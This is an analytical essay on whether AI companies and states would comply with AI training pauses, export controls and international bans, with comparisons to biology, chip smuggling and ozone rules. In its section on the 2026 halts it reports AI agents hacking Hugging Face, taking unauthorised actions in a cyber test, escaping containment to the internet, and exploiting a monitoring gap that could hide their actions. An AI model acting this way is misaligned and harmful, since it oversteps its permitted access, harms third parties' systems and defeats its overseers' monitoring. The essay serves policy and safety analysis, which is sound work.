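| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Disputed | Start a pandemic if a virus escaped |
| Consensus against editing embryos, from 2015 | He's experiment | Harm the children and possibly their descendants |
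| ICML's ban on language models, 2026 | 795 reviews | Give a paper an unfair or careless review |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence | Not in force | Cause a catastrophe, in its supporters' view |

ICML could delete the forbidden reviews and continue its conference. Nobody could reverse He Jiankui's experiment, but it directly affected only a few children, and the consensus survived because other scientists condemned him. A ban on superintelligence might not survive its first breach, so the fact that biologists have mostly followed their rules is not enough to show that such a ban would work.

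Even perfect compliance by a small group is limited evidence. If each of the 39 virologists had an independent 5% chance of breaking the H5N1 pause, there would still have been about a 14% chance that all of them complied, so their compliance cannot rule out a risk of that size. The same risk for each AI company would make a breach of a superintelligence ban quite likely. The virologists had also all volunteered to stop, whereas a ban would have to restrain the companies that most wanted to continue.

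## How firms have kept to pledges, orders and export controls

An AI company that stops training could lose far more than a virologist who pauses an experiment, so companies' record is better evidence of whether they would comply with a training ban. AI companies have made promises that nobody could enforce, and one had to obey a government order. Smugglers have made large profits by evading American controls on AI chips.

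### Promises to the White House

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased weights, the internal numbers that make up a trained model. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept them.

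Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. One indicator was whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report security flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. OpenAI scored 83% and Anthropic 80%, while Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%.

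The companies that a training ban would mainly bind scored higher than most. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the promises fitted their existing business practices, which would mean that the promises changed little about what they did.

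The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Poor security would matter a great deal under an AI ban, because someone who stole a forbidden model's weights would not need to train one. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

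A company that scored zero had not necessarily broken its promise, since it might have kept its security measures secret so that attackers could not study them. Some high scores were also uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them had no models that produced either. The commitments were so vague that the two researchers who independently scored each indicator disagreed 24% of the time. A 2023 forecast that the companies would keep their word could therefore have been right or wrong depending on who did the scoring.

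None of the indicators covered whether a company had stopped or delayed a model, so Anthropic's 80% does not show how likely it would be to honour a promise to pause.

### A shutdown within hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received an export-control directive from the US government, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

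Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the directive arrived. The government had given Anthropic 90 minutes, according to an anonymous source in International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide Just 72 Hours After Becoming*.

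Anthropic obeyed the order under protest. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt new releases. It also said the order did not follow a transparent and fair process. According to Tyler, people should be less willing to obey when they doubt that a process is fair, but such doubts made no visible difference here. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, so it was objecting to the procedure and the evidence.

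On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for testing them.

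This order was unusually easy to enforce. Only one company had to act, and it could switch the models off centrally. Any customer could see at once whether it had done so. The company's other models stayed available, so obeying did not close the business, and the episode lasted only 19 days. An order to withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have achieved much less, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

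Even so, part of the June order was hard to check. Customers knew they had lost access, but outsiders could not see whether Anthropic's foreign engineers had lost it too. Companies would carry out almost all their duties under a training ban on their own premises, where compliance is similarly hard to check.

The government has since made a less formal request, asking OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, describes the arrangement as a de facto model licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. The June order is not public either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

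Secret rules make compliance almost impossible to forecast. If companies ask officials what to do before each release and then do it, compliance will look perfect, but outsiders won't know whether the officials demanded a lot or a little.

### Chips that reached China

The Commerce Department uses the same kind of law to keep advanced AI chips out of China, with much less success. It began controlling exports of all such chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, thought smuggling was still fairly limited but expected larger operations.

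*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concludes that this prediction seems to have come true. The prediction is one of the few about compliance with an AI restriction whose outcome is at least roughly known. As Epoch AI describes it, though, it gave only a direction, not an amount.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. It was 90% confident that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

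Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by how much each sold. The largest unknown in the first method is the share of smuggling that is detected, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every known allegation were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million.

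| Period | Earlier estimate in H100-equivalents (90% range) | Epoch AI's estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total to end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS. CNAS (2025) estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The ranges are so wide that a 2023 forecast of 350,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 would fit the evidence, and so would one of 1.5 million. A government could have the same trouble judging compliance with an AI ban years after the ban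 began.

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

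By the median estimate, smuggled hardware made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Across Epoch AI's range, the share of China's computing power runs from about a fifth to well over half. Whether an official saw excellent compliance with the controls or a serious failure would therefore depend on whether they looked at worldwide sales or at China.

Prosecutors have begun to catch large operations. In the biggest case, they accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed much of it on to China. In October 2026 an FBI investigation of another scheme led to the arrest of a Californian company owner, who is accused of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling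 More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes similar methods across five prosecutions, including relabelled goods and firms that appeared legitimate.

Chip sellers may not know where their chips end up, or may not try hard enough to find out. US officials have found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). A CBS investigation reported that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (*Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It is generally legal to rent Chinese customers time on chips in other countries, so even perfect compliance would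 not keep the computing power from them.

Smuggling chips is profitable because black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Epoch AI lists one broker whose chips sold for $103 million, when their original price was about $50 million. If his chance of conviction was one in four, then by Becker's formula the punishment would have to be as bad for him as losing more than $212 million to outweigh his $53 million gain. One in four is also Epoch AI's middle guess for the share of smuggling that is detected. His Chinese customers faced even less risk of punishment, because selling these chips is not illegal inside China.

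### What regulators expected of firms

Forecasts of how companies will respond to regulation have a longer record outside AI. American agencies must estimate the cost of a major rule before they adopt it, and the estimate depends partly on what companies will do. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares such estimates with later studies of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

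Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's earlier working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covered 25 rules and looked separately at how much each one reduced pollution or other hazards. It counted a single-figure cost estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it.

| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
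| Reduction in pollution or hazard | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Industry sometimes spends less than expected on a rule because complying is cheaper than predicted, and sometimes because companies don't fully comply. Officials expected a strict limit on one pesticide residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three. Companies also spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, but mainly because many did not fully comply.

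A rule can cost less in total than officials predicted because it is more expensive to obey than they thought, so fewer firms comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, at a total cost of $100 million. If the filter turns out to cost $2 million and only 40 factories install it, the total is $80 million. The agency has overestimated the total cost by $20 million because it expected far too many factories to comply.

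The pollution figures come closest to a base rate for forecasts about firms. Of the 23 rules that Harrington and colleagues could judge, agencies predicted the reduction in pollution about right for 10, and they overestimated it about twice as often as they underestimated it. Some of these errors were not about compliance, because agencies had overestimated how much pollution there was to begin with or had chosen measures that worked badly even when people obeyed.

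A tendency to overestimate costs doesn't prove bias, either. Suppose a rule has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $11 billion. The average is $2 billion, so an honest agency that forecasts the average will be too high nine times out of ten.

The sample also overrepresents economic incentives such as tradable permits, which eight of the 25 rules used. Such incentives were rare in practice but popular with the economists who do these studies. Agencies seldom collect the data that would give a fairer sample. Every administration since President Carter's has urged them to review old rules, but the reviews rarely compare the original estimates with actual costs and benefits, according to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021).

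### The return of CFC-11

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, once looked like a clear case of cheap compliance. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making the compound that replaced CFC-12 in most new American car air conditioners a few years later. Insulating-foam makers also found substitutes for CFC-11. Harrington and colleagues concluded that regulators overestimated the cost because they did not foresee these innovations.

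Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11 by 2010, and they officially reported that they had. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which pointed to new, unreported production. Other researchers later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to CFC-11. Emissions fell quickly after the discovery and the Chinese crackdown that followed.

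A forecaster who relied on official reports in 2015 would have scored a prediction of full compliance with the ozone treaty as correct. Scientists found the breach because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where monitoring stations far from any factory can measure it. Detection still took about five years. The ozone treaty could survive that delay, but a superintelligence ban might not. A secret training run releases no such gas. It does use a lot of electricity, but investigators would have to distinguish it from a data center's ordinary work.

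### From one company to the whole world

Companies in these cases mostly obeyed when others could easily see a breach and they gave up little by obeying. The strength of the law predicted compliance less well. The June order and the chip controls both carried penalties under American export law, but Anthropic could not have hidden a breach for more than a few hours, while a chip broker could hope to double his money without anyone noticing. How long a restriction lasts may also matter. Anthropic obeyed for less than three weeks, and it might have gone to court if the order had lasted a year.

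The June order is therefore a reasonable guide to how a large American developer would respond in the first weeks of a ban on releasing a model. It is weaker evidence about a ban on training, because training is harder to observe than release, and weaker still about a ban that has to bind buyers and brokers worldwide.

A worldwide ban might have to control a large stock of smuggled chips. Epoch AI likens its median estimate of smuggled computing power to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a forbidden training run may not need many of them. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 2,400 H100s would reach the Sanders–Casar bill's limit of 10^25 operations in about four months. Epoch AI's list includes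 a reported order of exactly that size, which a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

With a higher limit, fewer parties could break the ban, and their data centers would be larger and easier to find. Enforcement would resemble the June order more than the hunt for smuggled chips. But a higher limit would also permit more capable models, and it would have to fall if developers learned to get the same results with less computing power. China's participation could make a larger difference. A Chinese company can currently buy a smuggled chip without breaking Chinese law, but the purchase would be illegal under a treaty that Beijing enforced.

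## What experts predicted about AI pauses, and what the companies did

People have argued since 2023 about whether AI companies would ever stop training voluntarily. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both did, for between a few days and several weeks. These halts make it possible to check some of the predictions, though most were too vague to score.

### The 2023 letter and its critics

Critics of the March 2023 open letter predicted that companies would ignore its request for a six-month pause, or that nobody could enforce a moratorium.

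The first prediction was right. No leading laboratory announced a halt before the six months ended in September 2023. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. The second prediction has not been tested, because no government tried to impose the moratorium. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied to released models, not to training.

The usual explanation for the letter's failure is competition, since a laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others. Amodei (2026) gave a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that slowing down "made little sense back then" because the companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to fix such dangers would have been like studying human psychology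 by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei had a reason to defend his company's record, and he was writing more than three years later. But if he is even partly right, the letter's failure is weaker evidence about competition than it seems, because a company that sees no use in stopping will keep training whether or not it has rivals.

### The first halts

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. The break-in surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had halted some of its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

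The halt covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. A second reason for stopping was that tests suggested OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of cyber capability.

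Two weeks later Anthropic said it had also paused training on unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the pause to two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Both companies asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review what had gone wrong, but neither seems to have asked anyone to confirm that training had stopped.

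According to the headline, Anthropic followed OpenAI, but the order is uncertain. Both companies were reacting to events in July, and both disclosed their halts afterwards. Why Anthropic stopped matters for applying Granovetter's threshold model. If it stopped because OpenAI had, one other company's halt was enough to make it join. But if each company was dealing with its own accident, the halts provide no evidence of how either responds to its rivals.

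Some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter in July for both halts. One popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked the companies to halt "proactively" next time, before anyone loses control of a model.

### The call of 12 September

Amodei published his essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September. He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically. He also thought that a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

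Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed at 12:30 pm, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction at 7 pm. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

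It is unclear what these executives had agreed to. Altman explained that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Nobody can tell whether OpenAI kept to this, because its speed without the agreement can't be observed.

Sceptics replied within days. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the call was an attempt to capture the regulators or an election trick. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought a slowdown was possible in theory but called the coordination it would need "highly unrealistic".

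President Trump rejected the idea later that month. He agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported this, and also that OpenAI had just stopped training its latest models.

### OpenAI stops again

Condon linked the timing of OpenAI's second halt to the company's disclosure, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report tied the halt to an internal research model that had found a gap, on 20 September, in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet.

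OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the halt lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the escape, or about six if it began a few hours after the Friday disclosure, as Condon suggests. OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI tested its safeguards by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

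Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough and announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event. During those three weeks, a forecaster could easily have been wrong about whether OpenAI was still pausing.

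### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and to protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

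According to Lotz, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether there was any way to tell a real pause from "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. That is possible, but very few insiders may know enough to do so, because only a few people need to know what the company had originally planned for November.

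Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI was in September to establish whether its halt really happened. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company, and his first essay called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If they reported that pretraining did wait until January, this halt would be much better established than the other three.

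| Halt | Trigger | Length | What stopped | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | The incident, through outside reviews |
| Anthropic, reported 2 September | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | The incidents, through METR |
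| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet on 20 September | About 6 to 11 days | Training of the most capable models | Little, and the restart became public three weeks late |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | None | At least six weeks, to January | Pretraining of the next model | Possibly the delay itself, through evaluators inside the company |

### What the halts cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. He thinks American companies are usually at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks would be an eighth to a quarter of that.

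*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model of AI progress in which the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think this figure is slightly too low. They estimate that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

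Both assessments could be right, because they measure different things. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers even if the delay barely slows its research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was also improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if the company made no progress for six weeks out of 26, it would achieve as much in the other 20 as in 40 weeks at the old speed.

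Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and ABC News reported that they rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. This is only weak evidence against the expectation that shareholders would punish any delay, because it covers one day of trading and something else may have caused the rise.

Safeguards that stay in place after a pause could reduce training more than the pause itself. According to the headline of *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI added 20% to its computing costs for monitoring in August. If that increase applied to all of its training and its supply of chips stayed the same, OpenAI could do only 83% (1/1.2) as much training as before. Over a year it would lose the equivalent of almost nine weeks of training, compared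 with two for the pause. Anyone forecasting how far companies will restrain themselves should probably consider lasting safeguards as well as pauses.

### What is left of the argument from competition

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 without any promise that Google or Musk's company would do the same, and Anthropic delayed its next model the same year, in the month it went public. These decisions refute the strongest form of the argument from competition, which is that no AI company will slow down unless its rivals have to.

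The evidence is still consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that competition keeps voluntary halts short and partial, so that companies give up fairly little. The longest halt with a stated length lasted about six weeks, whereas the 2023 letter asked for at least 26. Anthropic continued other research during its delay, and OpenAI continued smaller runs in August. Three of the four halts also followed an accident. A company whose models keep breaking into other people's computers has to repair its training systems whatever its rivals are doing, so these three halts are only modest evidence of willingness to give up an advantage. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because nothing had forced it, although it is also the easiest halt to explain as a change of schedule.

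Competition can also encourage restraint. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

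The threat of legislation also pushed companies toward caution. Berkowitz thought a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, and the midterm elections were 51 days away at the time. Anyone who bases a forecast on the halts of 2026 is therefore assuming that staff, customers and politicians will keep rewarding caution. If they lose interest, companies might behave as they did in 2023 again.

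None of the four halts shows what a company would do if a rival pulled far ahead while the company waited. The argument from competition gives its clearest prediction for that situation, which a pause of several years would quite likely create.

The halts were voluntary, but they make it harder for a developer to justify disobeying a law by claiming that stopping is technically impossible. OpenAI stopped and restarted its most advanced training within two weeks.

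### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change that belief, so this promise is even harder to check than the delay.

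Only the word "infeasible" is a forecast about behaviour, and it seems to be mainly about China. In September Amodei had ranked possible international agreements by feasibility, with an agreement against narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, first and a full pause last. He also argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, China will overtake them.

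He estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This implies that if American companies had been that far ahead in 2023, they could just about have taken the six-month pause proposed in that year's letter without falling behind China. A pause of several years would put them behind unless China joined it.

Lifland and his colleagues accept much of this reasoning but reach the opposite conclusion. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown at home cannot be enough. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is less strict than the permanent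 ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, but it would begin with a much more drastic step than anything the companies have taken.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how to act on an uncertain forecast. Amodei treats Chinese non-compliance as a reason not to start a pause, while Lifland would start one and find out whether China would agree. Lifland's approach would at least produce evidence, since a refusal in actual negotiations would be far more informative than an expert's opinion about how China would respond. But it would use up some of the American lead, and Chinese negotiators could drag out the talks for as long as the pause suited them. The value of trying depends on how likely China is to agree, which neither man estimates in his essay.

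OpenAI's position is close to Amodei's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote *People must remain in control of the future*, which was published on the same day. It says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz describes these as evolving limits. If a company had a say in how such a limit evolved, it could shape the limit so that it always complied.

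### Which predictions can be scored

| Prediction | Made in | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies will ignore the request for a six-month pause | 2023 | No leading laboratory announced a halt in those six months | Right |
| Nobody could enforce a moratorium | 2023 | No government tried | Untested |
| A coordinated slowdown is "highly unrealistic" (Wachter) | September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down separately | No deadline |
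| The United States will not be "putting on brakes" (Trump) | September 2026 | The government ordered no halt, but two companies halted training | Depends on who "the United States" is |
| OpenAI will have to pause again (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Open | No deadline, so it can never be wrong |
| OpenAI will not go public in 2026 (Altman) | September 2026 | Open until 31 December | Can be scored at the end of the year |
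| Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland) | December 2026 | Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay | Precise, but cannot be scored |

The one clear success, predicting that companies would ignore the letter, took little insight, because a benchmark that always predicts "no change" would have given the same forecast. Suppose someone had predicted at the start of every month from April 2023 that no leading AI company would announce a halt to training that month. They would have been right for 40 months in a row, through July 2026, and wrong in three of the next four. Their overall accuracy of 93% would look excellent, but they would have missed the only events a planner needed to know about.

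Most of the other predictions can't be scored because they leave out a date, a threshold or a way to find out what happened. Lifland's has a number, but it compares the real world with one in which Anthropic did not delay, so its accuracy depends on the model that produced it. Sacks's dare also left out how much slowing would count and by when, so he could say the halts met his challenge or dismiss them as a show.

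Much of the debate depends on the claim that "competition makes it impossible for AI companies to pause," so it is worth rewriting as specific forecasts. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster who believed the claim gave a 5% chance to each of two events. The first was that at least two leading developers would announce during the year that they had stopped some training for safety reasons. This happened, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. The second was that at least one would stop all its large training runs for six months. This did not happen, so the forecast gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0025. How accurate the belief was therefore depends on what counts as a pause.

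A version for next year could read: "Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no training run above 10^25 operations in progress for the same 30 consecutive days in 2027? The answer is yes only if an outside evaluator with access to their computing records confirms this in a statement published by 31 January 2028."

Each part of the question settles a point that the halts of 2026 left open to dispute. The question counts every kind of large training run, so a company could not satisfy it by delaying pretraining while continuing reinforcement learning. The companies must stop during the same 30 days, which excludes companies that take turns to repair their systems, and the deadline prevents anyone from claiming that the pause is still to come. The outside evaluator matters most, because without one the companies would be judging their own compliance. The drawback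 is that if two companies stopped but no evaluator published a statement confirming it, the answer would still be no.

A forecaster should also answer an easier question, such as whether any of the five companies will announce a halt of at least two weeks. Yes to the easier question and no to the harder one, which would have been the answers for 2026, would support the weaker form of the argument from competition. Yes to both would be evidence against it.

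## How a governance plan can allow for wrong compliance forecasts

Even a precise forecast with a specific date can be wrong, so a government planning an AI pause has to decide how much of the plan should depend on one. Verification reduces that dependence by letting outsiders check whether a company or country is complying. Recent proposals for international limits on AI all include verification, but each also has a part that works only with voluntary compliance.

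### What current plans assume

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed an early scheme that relied mostly on goodwill. All frontier developers would halt related work whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, from purely voluntary to legally required, and noted that by default nobody would monitor or enforce the halt.

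Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) trust governments and companies much less. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The drafters rejected voluntary submission of chips because some owners would refuse and each power would assume the other was hiding chips. The drafters think a breakout, meaning an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone can intervene, "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

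The checks on undeclared sites are weaker. A country that suspects a hidden data center could ask for a challenge inspection, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

The treaty would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, which is the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If secret research continued at the usual pace for three years, reaching the same capability would take one twenty-seventh as many operations, which those 16 chips could perform in about a month. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development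 for the sake of safety*, makes the general point that any computing power outside the rules becomes more potent as algorithms improve.

Inspectors can check the limit on chips fairly well, but the limit would gradually fail if researchers ignored the research ban. To enforce the ban, the drafters propose interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but concede that a small project might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including some for finding secret projects.

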